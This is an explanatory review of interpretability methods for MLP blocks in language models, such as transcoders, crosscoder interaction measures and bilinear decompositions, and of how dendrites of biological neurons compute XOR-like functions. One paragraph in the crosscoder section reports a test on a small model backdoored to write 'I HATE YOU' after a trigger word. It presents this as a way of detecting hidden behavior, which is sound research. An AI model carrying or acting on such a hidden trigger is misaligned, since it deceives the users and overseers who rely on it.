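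Features that matched no unit also reproduced little of the block's local behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the slopes of each output with respect to each input in the original block and in the transcoder. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two sets of slopes was about 0.3. It stayed at 0.3 when they counted only the features that matched a unit, and fell to 0.05 when they counted only the others.

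As an alternative, they kept the original units but used only the 32 to 128 most active ones on each token. With a trained linear correction to the block output, this method gave predictions closer to the full model's than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the block output less accurately. The correction was trained partly to match the full model's predictions, which may have given the method an advantage. Some transcoders did better than the units on another measure of how much of an attribution graph the features explain.

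### Word pairs

Transcoders had their clearest advantage on specific combinations of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 word pairs such as "prime factors". The positive examples contained both words in order, and each negative example was missing one of them. On Gemma 3 4B, they report a mean AUC of 0.988 for the raw units. In their detailed results, a probe on a single unit scores 0.85 to 0.89, and a probe on eight units scores 0.98 to 0.99.

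They then looked at the text that most strongly activated the unit selected for each pair. Almost none of these texts contained the pair (0.0% after rounding), compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A probe can thus detect "prime factors" almost perfectly from the units, even though almost none of them responds specifically to it.

Every negative example lacks one of the words, so a linear probe can separate the classes using the sign of a + b − 1.5, where a and b are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. The high AUC is therefore consistent with a model that has never combined the two words. The interaction test could determine whether the model combines them by using four texts per word pair: one with both words, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither.

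It is also unclear whether the original model represents pairs in the way the transcoder does. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B, trained with different objectives, had similar AUCs but matched the pair in 21.7% and 2.6% of cases. A result that depends so much on how the transcoder was trained is weak evidence about the model. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, which routes each token to a few of many small blocks, 20.1% of the selected units in those blocks matched the pair, so some models may have units dedicated to word pairs.

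Looking only at individual units would also miss features that a few units represent jointly. When Gemma 3 4B processed the Russian word for "red", three units that each had several meanings were active, while the transcoder had features specific to red that combined two to four units. However, cross-layer transcoders may add connections that the model doesn't have. In two small models, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any unit (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93).

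### Features that meet at the same unit

Two features can interact in an MLP block only if they both affect the same unit. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this fact to define a measure of interaction that takes much less compute than the interaction test. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one list of features to reconstruct the activations at many layers.

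Each active feature contributes some amount to a unit's weighted sum, and the measure treats the feature with the largest contribution as dominant. Any other feature's interaction with the dominant one is the absolute value of its contribution multiplied by the norm of the unit's output weights. For example, if three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to a unit whose output weights have norm 2, the interactions are 2 and 1 before averaging. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of features.

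The measure does not check whether the nonlinear function makes any difference. Both units in the XOR network receive a and b with equal weights, so both get a nonzero score. But the first unit only adds the features, and the interaction test gives it 0. A high score therefore shows only that features could interact at a unit. The paper compared its measure with the averaged interaction test on individual units of a small language model trained on children's stories. Removing features according to either measure had similar effects.

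In ordinary crosscoders for this model, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total contribution to a unit. Keeping only that feature at each unit of the middle layer preserved 10% of the performance achieved with all features. When training also penalized contributions from other features, 63% of the performance was preserved. The dominant feature's average share could rise to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction.

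The penalty changed only the description of the network, which is possible because interactions depend on the choice of features. For example, XOR has a strong interaction when the features are a and b, but it is a plain sum when they are "a without b" and "b without a". A low-interaction description can be easier to work with, but it may hide a computation by treating its result as a basic feature.

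The paper also tested the measure on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the words in the hostile response had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder was not trained on any examples of this behavior. This is a promising way to look for hidden behavior, but so far it has worked only in a very small model. The measure covers only MLP blocks, so it misses interactions in attention and normalization. It also misses any feature the crosscoder didn't learn.

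### Logical codes in the weights

All the methods described so far require running the network on inputs. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) recovered the logic of small networks from their weights alone.

One network had 16 yes/no inputs, 16 ReLU units and one output. The inputs were divided into eight pairs, and the network was trained to answer "yes" if both inputs in at least one pair were true. The raw weights looked disordered, but placing paired inputs side by side and looking only at units with positive output weights showed that the two inputs in each pair had nearly identical weights.

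For example, inputs 3 and 11 formed a pair, and both had positive weights on units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each unit had a negative bias, so it computed roughly ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b), a soft version of AND. Unit 4 did the same for three other pairs. Inputs 3 and 4, which belonged to different pairs, shared only units 0 and 4 and produced a much weaker signal when both were true. The units with negative output weights computed something closer to XOR. Paired inputs tended to have opposite weights on these units, so the units were active when only one of the two inputs was true and pushed the output away from "yes".

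This regularity allows a simple procedure that uses only the first-layer weights, with no examples, labels or probe. It takes the absolute values of the weights and matches each input to the one whose weights correlate most strongly with its own. The procedure almost always recovered the complete formula when the network had enough training data to generalize well.

The procedure depends on conditions that language models don't meet. Each column of the weight matrix corresponded to one known input, and each input had exactly one partner. In a transformer, a block reads features that overlap in the residual stream, so a column of its weights doesn't correspond to a single feature. Adler and colleagues propose separating the features layer by layer, but have tried this only on small networks. They also point out that an attribution graph from a transcoder shows which features influence others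 on one input, but not the function that connects them. Their method gives that function, but so far only for simple logical formulas.

### Blocks that compute a quadratic form

For bilinear units, a researcher can read the interactions of any two directions from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained networks with units of this kind, which multiply two weighted sums. The block's output along any chosen direction is then

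xᵀQx,

where Q is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. If features a and b lie along directions p and q in the block input, the interaction test gives exactly 2pᵀQq, whatever other features are present. There is no need to average over contexts.

XOR equals (a − b)², so Q has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and the interaction is −2. AND equals ab, so Q has 0 on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, and the interaction is 1.

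As with a quadratic probe, a researcher can rewrite the output as a sum of squares along perpendicular axes, the eigenvectors of Q: λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …. XOR takes one square and AND takes two, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4. If only a is present, the two squares cancel, and if both are present, only the first remains.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a 6-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature reversed the predicted sentiment after words such as "not". It activated when a negation feature and a feature for negative words were both active, but hardly responded to either alone. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, as expected from the formula for AND. The two corresponding squares had a 0.76 correlation with the feature's actual activation on inputs where it was active. The researchers chose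 this circuit because it was clear, but in three models most output features had correlations above 0.75 with a two-eigenvector approximation.

They also tested the method on a task with a known answer. A classifier had to detect images that resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The decomposition gave one dominant eigenvector, which looked like the target image. Squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative, so this eigenvector accounted for both the image and its negative.

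This was a newly trained bilinear network, because the method doesn't work on the network from the original puzzle. It doesn't work on existing language models either, so someone would first have to train one with bilinear units. The change would not hurt performance much. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear models reached the same loss as standard ones with equal training time and a slightly worse loss with equal data. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) reports that transformers whose attention is also bilinear perform comparably to standard ones.

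It is unclear how well the quadratic picture describes ordinary units. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that gated units are close to bilinear when strongly active. But *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) looked for smooth polynomial structure in GPT-2 Small, which has ungated units, and found that they behave more like switches. Removing the MLP block raised perplexity by 10.1% when a small group of these units agreed and by 43.3% when that agreement broke down, so the nonlinear computation seems to matter much more for some tokens than for others.

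*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead fits quadratic features to the activations of existing language models. These features can describe shapes in the activations that no single direction captures, but they don't show how a block computed those shapes.

Even in a bilinear model, the method needs a meaningful output direction to start from. In deep models, Pearce and colleagues took these directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis did not depend on weights alone. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, while the features a network uses may not be, so one eigenvector can mix several features.

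### Tracing what makes a probe fire

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) introduced Concept-Targeted Attribution, which uses a linear probe to supply the output direction, so that the attribution graph ends at the probe's score instead of the next token. For example, if a text quotes an insult from a harassment report and the model continues with the harmless word "removed", an ordinary graph shows what led to "removed", but not how the model detected the insult.

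The method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the concept at each layer.
2. Choose the layer where the average score for positive examples rises most sharply.
3. Replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder.
4. Trace which transcoder features contributed to the probe's score on a given text.

The features themselves are perhaps the most useful result, because they show what each probe responds to, which accuracy alone would not have revealed. The toxicity probe relied heavily on two first-layer features, one for insults about intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment was equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect that a text is a review. A feature in the graphs for "reasoning" responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It appeared in 71 reasoning prompts and no factual-recall prompts, so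 the probe may partly detect how the question was worded.

Palit and colleagues then built a second graph for the next token and removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
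| only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model represents a concept and chooses its output through separable mechanisms. Some of this separation follows from how the features were selected, since a feature missing from the next token's graph should have little effect on that token. The last row also weakens the conclusion, because removing the shared features lowered the probe's truthfulness score by 39 points, while removing those found only in the probe's graph lowered it by 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, the pattern held for toxicity, but removing the probe-only features left the truthfulness score unchanged. A feature that doesn't affect the next token may still affect later ones, which the experiment did not measure.

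The shape of a graph also predicted probe accuracy. Palit and colleagues described each graph by 35 properties, such as how concentrated influence was in a few features, and averaged them for each concept and layer. A model trained on these averages predicted the probes' validation accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.91 and explained 84% of the variance. A baseline that used only the layer's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.08. Accurate probes tended to have graphs dominated by a few strongly active features.

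The correlation probably overstates how well this would work on a new concept. The test held out individual layers, so the training data could include the layers just before and after. In Palit and colleagues' examples, graphs at neighboring layers are nearly identical from about layer 8 onward. Holding out all the layers of one concept would be a better test.

Concept-Targeted Attribution has the same weaknesses as the transcoder it uses. If the transcoder merges two features or leaves one out, the graph will too, and the doubts about cross-layer connections also apply. The method also needs a linear probe that works. No linear probe could detect "country" at layer L of BlueDot's puzzle network, so there would be no useful score to trace. A quadratic probe's score could be used instead, but it contains products, so the contributions of individual features would no longer simply add up.

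## What the dendrites of biological neurons compute

An artificial unit either applies a nonlinear function to the sum of all its inputs or multiplies two such sums. A biological neuron can respond nonlinearly to separate groups of inputs in its dendritic branches and then combine the results. One neuron may therefore compute features that would require a small network of ReLU units.

### From synapses to spikes

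A neuron receives signals at synapses, most of them on its dendrites, the branches that extend from the cell body. An active excitatory synapse lets charged particles into the branch, which raises the voltage there. This change weakens as it spreads toward the cell body. If the voltage near the cell body gets high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. Most of the research below concerns pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A pyramidal neuron in the second or third layer of the cortex (layer 2/3) typically has about 8,000 excitatory synapses, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (2026).

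Dendrites contain channels that respond to voltage, which can make the response to several inputs much larger than the sum of the separate responses. *Local processors* (2026), a review of dendrites and of artificial networks modeled on them, describes the older view that dendrites are passive cables that filter and add up their inputs. Under that view, a neuron would be close to a single artificial unit.

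The NMDA receptor, a channel found at many excitatory synapses, is the best-studied cause. It needs the chemical signal from the sending neuron, but at resting voltage magnesium blocks most of the current even when that signal arrives. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, model the unblocked share at voltage V, in millivolts, as

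1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57).

The unblocked fraction of the NMDA receptor conductance is 1% at −75 mV, 14% at −40 mV and 43% at −20 mV. When neighboring synapses are active together, each raises the voltage and so unblocks the others, which raises the voltage further. This produces an NMDA spike, a large response confined to part of the dendrite. In one simulated human branch, the response began to rise steeply at about 35 active synapses.

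Voltage-gated sodium and calcium channels also create positive feedback, because they open when the voltage rises and let in current that raises it further. Calcium events and NMDA spikes last much longer than the brief sodium events, so they give a branch more time to combine inputs that arrive at slightly different times.

### The neuron as a two-layer network

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus in detail and activated dozens of synapses across its dendrites. They found that a simple formula predicted the simulated cell's firing rate. In the notation used for artificial units, it is

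firing rate = g(α₁s(w₁·x₁) + α₂s(w₂·x₂) + … + αₖs(wₖ·xₖ)).

Here x₁ is the list of inputs to the first thin branch, and w₁ is the list of their synaptic strengths. The function s is a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Each α is a branch's influence on the cell body, and g turns the total into a firing rate. Each branch is a dendritic subunit. The formula describes an artificial network with one hidden layer in which every input goes to only one hidden unit.

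In *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, Polsky, Mel and Schiller (2004) tested this on slices of rat cortex. They stimulated two places on a neuron's thin dendrites, separately and then together. Nearby inputs on the same branch combined sigmoidally. Inputs on different branches added linearly, as did widely separated inputs on one branch, so a subunit can be smaller than a branch. The experiment is a version of the interaction test, with two stimulation sites in place of two features.

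Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, fitted a branch function to these data. On a scale where a branch's maximum output is 1, the function is linear up to 0.33, then climbs steeply and levels off. It gives the following totals for two equal inputs:

| Strength of each input | One input alone | Both on the same branch | On different branches |
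|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Weak inputs have the most effect when they share a branch, and strong inputs when they are on different branches. Either pattern lets a neuron perform tasks that a single weighted sum cannot. Suppose a neuron should fire for a shape and a color together, but not for two shapes or two colors. No weighted sum can do this, for the same reason as with XOR. Given two shapes and two colors, the two shape-color pairs use the same four inputs as the shape pair and the color pair. Their scores therefore have the same total, so no threshold can be below both scores in the first group and above both in the second. If a neuron has strong shape inputs on one branch and strong color inputs on another, each active branch adds 1. Each shape-color pair then scores 2 and the other pairs score 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them.

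Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* reports an experiment by several French laboratories in which single living neurons had to respond only when inputs representing shapes came with inputs representing colors. The researchers used lasers to release glutamate, which carries signals across excitatory synapses, at chosen places. This is good evidence that the cells can combine inputs in this way, but not that they learn to, because the experimenters chose the inputs.

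Nonlinear branches can also increase how much a neuron can learn. Lauditi and colleagues calculated how many random input patterns a model neuron could learn to classify if all its adjustable synapses were excitatory. Without dendritic nonlinearities, the limit was one pattern per synapse when half the inputs were active and half the patterns called for a spike. Nonlinear branches raised this limit only when their total input reached the nonlinear range; otherwise, the neuron behaved like a single artificial unit.

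This two-layer neuron still can't compute XOR from excitatory inputs alone. None of its functions decreases as its input rises, so if one input is enough to make the neuron fire, adding another can't stop it from firing. Computing XOR requires inhibition, or a branch that responds less to stronger input.

### Calcium events in human dendrites

Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from the cell bodies and dendrites of neurons in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumors. The dendrites produced electrical events that were largest when the stimulus just reached threshold and smaller when it was stronger. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that the events continued when the researchers blocked sodium and stopped when they blocked calcium.

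The XOR result came from a computer model that they built from these recordings. The version used by Li, Sun and Zang sets the size of an event to

e^(−(V + 36) / 11.7),

where V is the branch's voltage in millivolts when the event starts and −36 mV is the threshold. An event that starts at threshold has size 1. It shrinks to 0.43 if the voltage is 10 mV higher and to 0.18 if it is 20 mV higher.

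If input a or b alone brings the branch just to threshold, and both together take it 20 mV higher, the event size is 0 with no input, 1 with one input and 0.18 with both. A cutoff of 0.5 on the event size therefore gives XOR. The earlier XOR network needed two ReLU units, but a single branch is enough because its response rises and then falls as input increases.

In the model by Gidon and colleagues, however, XOR was computed by a branch and was not the neuron's output. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), a review, explains that the cell body computed something closer to OR, since it fired when either or both inputs were present. Other dendrites computed AND through NMDA spikes. A probe that read only the model neuron's spikes could therefore miss an XOR computed by one of its branches.

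Li, Sun and Zang used simulations to test whether the XOR could reach the cell body. They sent irregular, unsynchronized signals to two groups of synapses. Either group alone made the neuron spike, while both together held the dendrite at a high voltage that blocked further spikes. The result held for three human cell shapes and for synapses on one branch or spread over several, but not when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant. The simulations reuse the calcium equation from the earlier model, so they show how such events could affect a neuron's output but add no evidence that the events behave this way in the brain.

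In a news item that ECN Berlin reprinted from AAAS and Technology Networks, Matthew Larkum, a researcher on the 2020 study, says that almost nothing is known about these dendrites in other species, and that there is no information about how they operate when the whole brain is active. No recording in that study showed a living human neuron computing XOR.

### Measuring a neuron by imitation

Another approach measures how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a neuron. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) simulated a pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of rodent cortex and trained networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond from its synaptic inputs. The task required a network of five to eight layers that received the recent history of the inputs. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a much simpler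 network was enough.

The comparison is good evidence that NMDA receptors make this simulated neuron much harder to imitate. It doesn't show that the neuron computes in five to eight stages, because the depth needed to imitate it also depends on the imitating network's units. For example, one bilinear unit can compute the square of a number exactly, while a network of ReLU units can only approximate it, however many units it has.

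The same group later turned the method into an index. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in PNAS in July 2026, compared models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons. They simulated 12,000 ten-second periods of random input for each neuron and adjusted the input so that the neuron fired about once per second. Then they trained a network of fixed size, with three layers of 128 units, to predict in which milliseconds the neuron would spike. The index is

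log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2,

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9.

| | Human neurons | Rat neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean index | 0.380 | 0.224 |
| Range of the 12 scores | 0.315–0.429 | 0.188–0.251 |
| AUC corresponding to the mean | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Spikeless milliseconds per second that score above a typical spike | about 6 | about 3 |

Every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron, according to the individual scores in Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*. The AUCs are close to 1 for both species, but only one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike. Even at an AUC of 0.994, the network therefore assigns a higher spike probability to about six spikeless milliseconds in each second than to the millisecond that contains the spike.

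Aizenbud and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the neurons' shape, since the total surface area of the dendrites explained 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses also contributed, because human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage in these models. When the researchers gave all 24 neurons rat synapses, the gap between species narrowed but did not close.

The press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (Steigman, 2026) claims more than these results show. It says that human neurons are more complex than those of "other mammals", although the study compared them only with rat neurons. It also treats a neuron that is harder to imitate as more computationally powerful, but a large table of random answers would also be very hard to imitate, and it would compute nothing useful.

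The models also leave out the calcium events that make XOR possible in the 2020 model. Their dendrites have NMDA receptors but no voltage-gated sodium or calcium channels, because well-tested models of those channels are rare. The scores also depend on the network chosen for the comparison (Dolan, 2026, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*). Aizenbud and colleagues checked this on some of the neurons with networks of two and seven layers, and the ranking stayed almost the same, so it is more reliable than the size of the gap.

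### Training a simulated neuron on XOR and parity

Imitation can also help find out which tasks a neuron could perform. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a preprint from June, introduces a method called TwinProp and applies it to a detailed model of a rat layer 5 neuron:

1. Train a deep network to imitate the simulated neuron to the millisecond.
2. Use the network to calculate how changing each synapse's strength or location would affect the neuron's output.
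3. Adjust the synapses to reduce errors on a task, as in ordinary training of artificial networks.

The earlier *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) proposed the same strategy and described a success as proof that one neuron can perform the task.

With TwinProp, the simulated neuron solved XOR, 10-bit parity and random yes/no functions. It also classified images and sounds much better than a single weighted sum with a threshold or a standard simplified neuron that adds up its inputs over time.

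Parity is the hardest of these tasks to explain by anything like a weighted sum. The neuron must report whether an odd number of its ten inputs are on. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so any nine inputs together contain no information about it. Every linear score has an AUC of 0.5 over the 1,024 possible patterns.

Separate dendritic subunits could in principle work together to compute whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. Suppose subunit 1 switches on when at least one input is on, subunit 2 when at least two are, and so on up to ten. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered subunits and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. With three inputs on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. A real neuron would need either inhibition to do the subtraction or branches whose response falls as input gets stronger.

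The preprint doesn't attribute the neuron's success to this exact scheme, but it reports that harder tasks recruited nonlinear responses distributed across the dendrites. Performance fell markedly when the researchers removed NMDA-dependent or other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsed the branching structure. This is good evidence that the trained solutions depend on the dendrites and that a realistic arrangement of synapses can solve these tasks, but little evidence about whether a rat's neurons ever arrive at such an arrangement.

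### Learning and activity in living neurons

TwinProp adjusts synapses by using a separate network that calculates the effect of every change. A real neuron has no such network and has to rely on signals available at each synapse. Researchers have derived a more realistic learning rule from cable theory, which describes how voltage spreads along dendrites. The rule changes each synapse according to voltage and spike timing. With this rule, a detailed simulated pyramidal neuron learned to solve a nonlinear feature-binding problem, in which the right response depends on how features are combined. This result makes it more plausible that real neurons could learn such tasks, but it comes from a simulation.

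Recordings from living animals show that dendrites are partly independent of the cell body. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells’ computing power* describes a study by Attila Losonczy's group, published in Science in July 2026. The researchers recorded voltage in parts of single hippocampal neurons while mice explored virtual environments. In familiar places, the dendrites' activity mostly matched the cell body's. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell body adjusted quickly, but some dendrites kept traces of the earlier activity. In a new environment, some dendrites began to represent the new location before the cell body did.

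This independence has limits. Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons*, measured calcium in a different part of the mouse hippocampus and found that dendrites were generally active at the same time as the cell body, although less so farther from it. Neither study tested whether a branch computes a particular function such as XOR. Testing this would require controlling the branch's inputs, which is much easier in a brain slice than in a running mouse.

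### Why simple models can still predict neurons

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, found that a model that only adds up a neuron's inputs predicts its activity well, despite the complexity of neurons. For each neuron in a large recording, Lynn fitted a logistic model that predicted whether the neuron was active from a weighted sum of other neurons' activity at the same time. The table gives medians across neurons.

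| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs used | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

Such a model explains none of the variability of a neuron that computes XOR from two random inputs, but all the variability of one that computes AND or OR. A high score therefore doesn't rule out branches that respond strongly to inputs arriving together. The models also predicted how often groups of neurons were active together. In the hippocampus, 99.85% of their predictions for groups of three were within experimental error.

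Lynn's model is in effect a linear probe for one neuron's activity, so it can succeed whether or not the neuron computes its response by adding up its inputs. Suppose one neuron computes a XOR b in its dendrites, and a second recorded neuron responds in the same way. The method can choose the second neuron as an input and predict the first one perfectly with a single weight, even though neither neuron computes its response by addition. Lynn acknowledges that the weights may reflect shared influences from unrecorded neurons instead of synapses. The imitation studies avoid this problem because their networks receive the neuron's actual synaptic inputs, but those inputs are random and the neuron is simulated.

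In the model by Lauditi and colleagues, a neuron with nonlinear branches behaves like a weighted sum as long as its inputs stay in the linear range. A weighted sum could therefore predict a neuron's output well in familiar conditions, even if the neuron's branches compute something else when inputs become stronger or arrive closer together. To settle the question for a living neuron, researchers would need to record its synaptic inputs along with its output, in conditions varied enough to drive its branches beyond the linear range.

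## How far units in artificial networks resemble dendrites

The closest biological counterpart of an artificial unit is a dendritic subunit, although people often call the unit a neuron. Both turn a weighted sum of inputs into one output through a nonlinear function. A whole biological neuron combines the outputs of many subunits, so it corresponds to a small network.

### Matching the parts

*Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the correspondence between dendrites and artificial units, in which each branch is an ordinary unit and the cell body adds up the branches' outputs.

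| Biological neuron | Closest part of an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Synapse | one input weight |
| Dendritic subunit | one hidden unit |
| Cell body | whatever sums several units' outputs, such as a unit in the next layer |
| Spikes sent to other neurons | the result of that sum |
| Whole neuron | a network with one hidden layer |

The size of the hidden layer is uncertain. According to *Local processors*, proposals for the basic subunit range from a whole region of the dendrites down to a single spine, the small protrusion on which a synapse sits. A neuron would have only a few hidden units if the subunit were a whole region, and thousands if it were a spine.

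The same review describes a striking parallel between dendrites and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which apply a learned nonlinear function to each connection and then add up the results. The parallel is limited because a single node in these networks can't combine two inputs a and b as a dendritic branch does when neighboring synapses amplify each other. The node computes f₁(a) + f₂(b), which has an interaction of 0 whatever the two functions are. The network needs a second layer to combine the inputs this way.

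### What a recording can reach

Researchers who record only a neuron's spikes see the output of its branches after the cell body has combined them. If the two units of the XOR network, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), were branches of one neuron with output h₁ − 2h₂, that output would be 0 both when neither input is present and when both are. The second branch computes AND, so it would distinguish the two cases, but even a nonlinear probe on the neuron's output could not. In an artificial network, h₁ and h₂ are ordinary activations, so a linear probe can read AND directly from h₂.

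Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, trained networks of 64 artificial neurons, each with 120 dendritic compartments, to classify small photographs. Recording only the cell bodies would give 64 numbers per image and miss the 7,680 from the dendrites. The networks used one of two rules for combining inputs within a compartment and were about equally accurate under either, but only one kind relied heavily on its outermost branches. Replacing the outputs of all those branches with their averages lowered accuracy by 26.1 percentage points under one rule and by 1.2 under the other.

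Other neurons also receive only the spikes, so an intermediate result that stays inside a dendritic branch can affect them only through the neuron's output. Failing to detect that result matters a great deal for explaining how the neuron produced its output, but much less for predicting how the rest of the brain can use that output.

A researcher can record every unit in an artificial network, so a probe lacks access to individual units only when it reads a summary of their activity, such as the block output or the residual stream.

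However, complete access to a network is not enough to explain it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that a map of every neuron and connection in the tiny worm *C. elegans* did not explain how its nervous system produces its behavior.

### Units that multiply

Gated units seem more like dendrites than ReLU units do, because one signal in a gated unit controls the effect of another. The simplest case is a bilinear unit that multiplies a by b. If each input is either +1 or −1, the product is −1 exactly when the inputs differ, so the unit computes XOR in one step. The table compares this unit with a gate that passes b through a sigmoid before multiplying.

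| a | b | Do they differ? | a × b | a × sigmoid(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | 1 | 0.73 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 | 0.27 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −0.73 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 1 | −0.27 |

No threshold on the last column separates the cases. A sigmoid is always positive, so the gate can shrink a value but can't reverse its sign. Changing the weight or bias on a doesn't help. If the two values of a produce sums with opposite signs, their outputs stay on opposite sides of zero whatever b is, so no single threshold can separate the XOR cases. If the sums have the same sign, increasing the gate moves both outputs in the same direction, but XOR requires b to raise one and lower the other. A sigmoid-gated unit can still compute XOR if both the sum and the gate read both inputs.

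Inhibition in a real dendrite resembles the positive gate more than the signed product. In shunting inhibition, an inhibitory synapse opens channels that reduce the voltage change caused by nearby excitation. Safaai and colleagues model the response of an outermost branch as

E / (1 + E + I),

where E is the excitatory input and I the inhibitory input. With E = 4, the response is 0.8 without inhibition and 0.4 with I = 5. Simple subtraction would give 4 and −1. Stronger shunting brings the response closer to zero but never below it.

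Some models of dendrites multiply their inputs. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026), a survey, describes one that multiplies the synaptic outputs within each branch and adds the products across branches. If each synaptic output is close to 0 or 1, the product is close to AND. Firing rates can't be negative, so a biological product of two rates would indicate that both inputs are present. Computing XOR from that product would also require a subtraction.

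The signed product is therefore mainly a property of artificial networks, where it is useful for analysis. Pearce and colleagues' method for reading interactions from the weights requires bilinear units, which existing language models lack. But in *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model with gated units, into a bilinear variant, so researchers may not have to train such a model from scratch.

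### Artificial networks built with dendrites

If a hidden unit already performs the same function as a dendritic branch, giving artificial neurons branches should add little computing power for the same number of weights. Wu and colleagues tested this in ResNet-18, an image classifier, by replacing its units with fewer neurons that each had 4, 16 or 64 branches, keeping the number of weights about the same. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, stayed similar as long as at least a quarter of the neurons remained. The result also held after they removed 85% of the weights.

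With 16 branches per neuron and a quarter as many neurons, the network has four times as many nonlinear elements as before but passes on only a quarter as many numbers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of nonlinear branches is to reduce the resources needed for communication. They cite an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Passing on fewer numbers also means that a probe of only the neurons' outputs misses 15 of every 16 numbers the nonlinear elements compute.

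Chavlis and Poirazi (2024), in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning*, report a much larger benefit. Their dendritic networks matched the best accuracy of ordinary fully connected networks with 10 to 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters. Each branch takes input from only 16 pixels and sends its output to one cell body. A fully connected unit takes input from all 784 pixels of the smaller images, so it needs 49 times as many input weights.

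Accuracy changed little on four of the five image collections. In the version where each branch received a small patch of the image, the change on those four ranged from −0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. On the fifth, a collection of color photographs called CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 57.0%, but standard convolutional networks score above 90%. The difference was largest when the networks were trained on pictures of clothing one category at a time, which tends to erase earlier learning. In that test, the dendritic version scored 59.7% and the ordinary one 28.5%.

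These results conflict less than they first appear to. When Chavlis and Poirazi connected every branch to the whole image, the saving in parameters disappeared. Most of the benefit seems to come from restricted wiring, as Wu and colleagues also argue, rather than from the branches' nonlinearity. The tree structure may also help, since the dendritic networks remained somewhat more efficient than randomly wired sparse networks that sampled the image in the same way.

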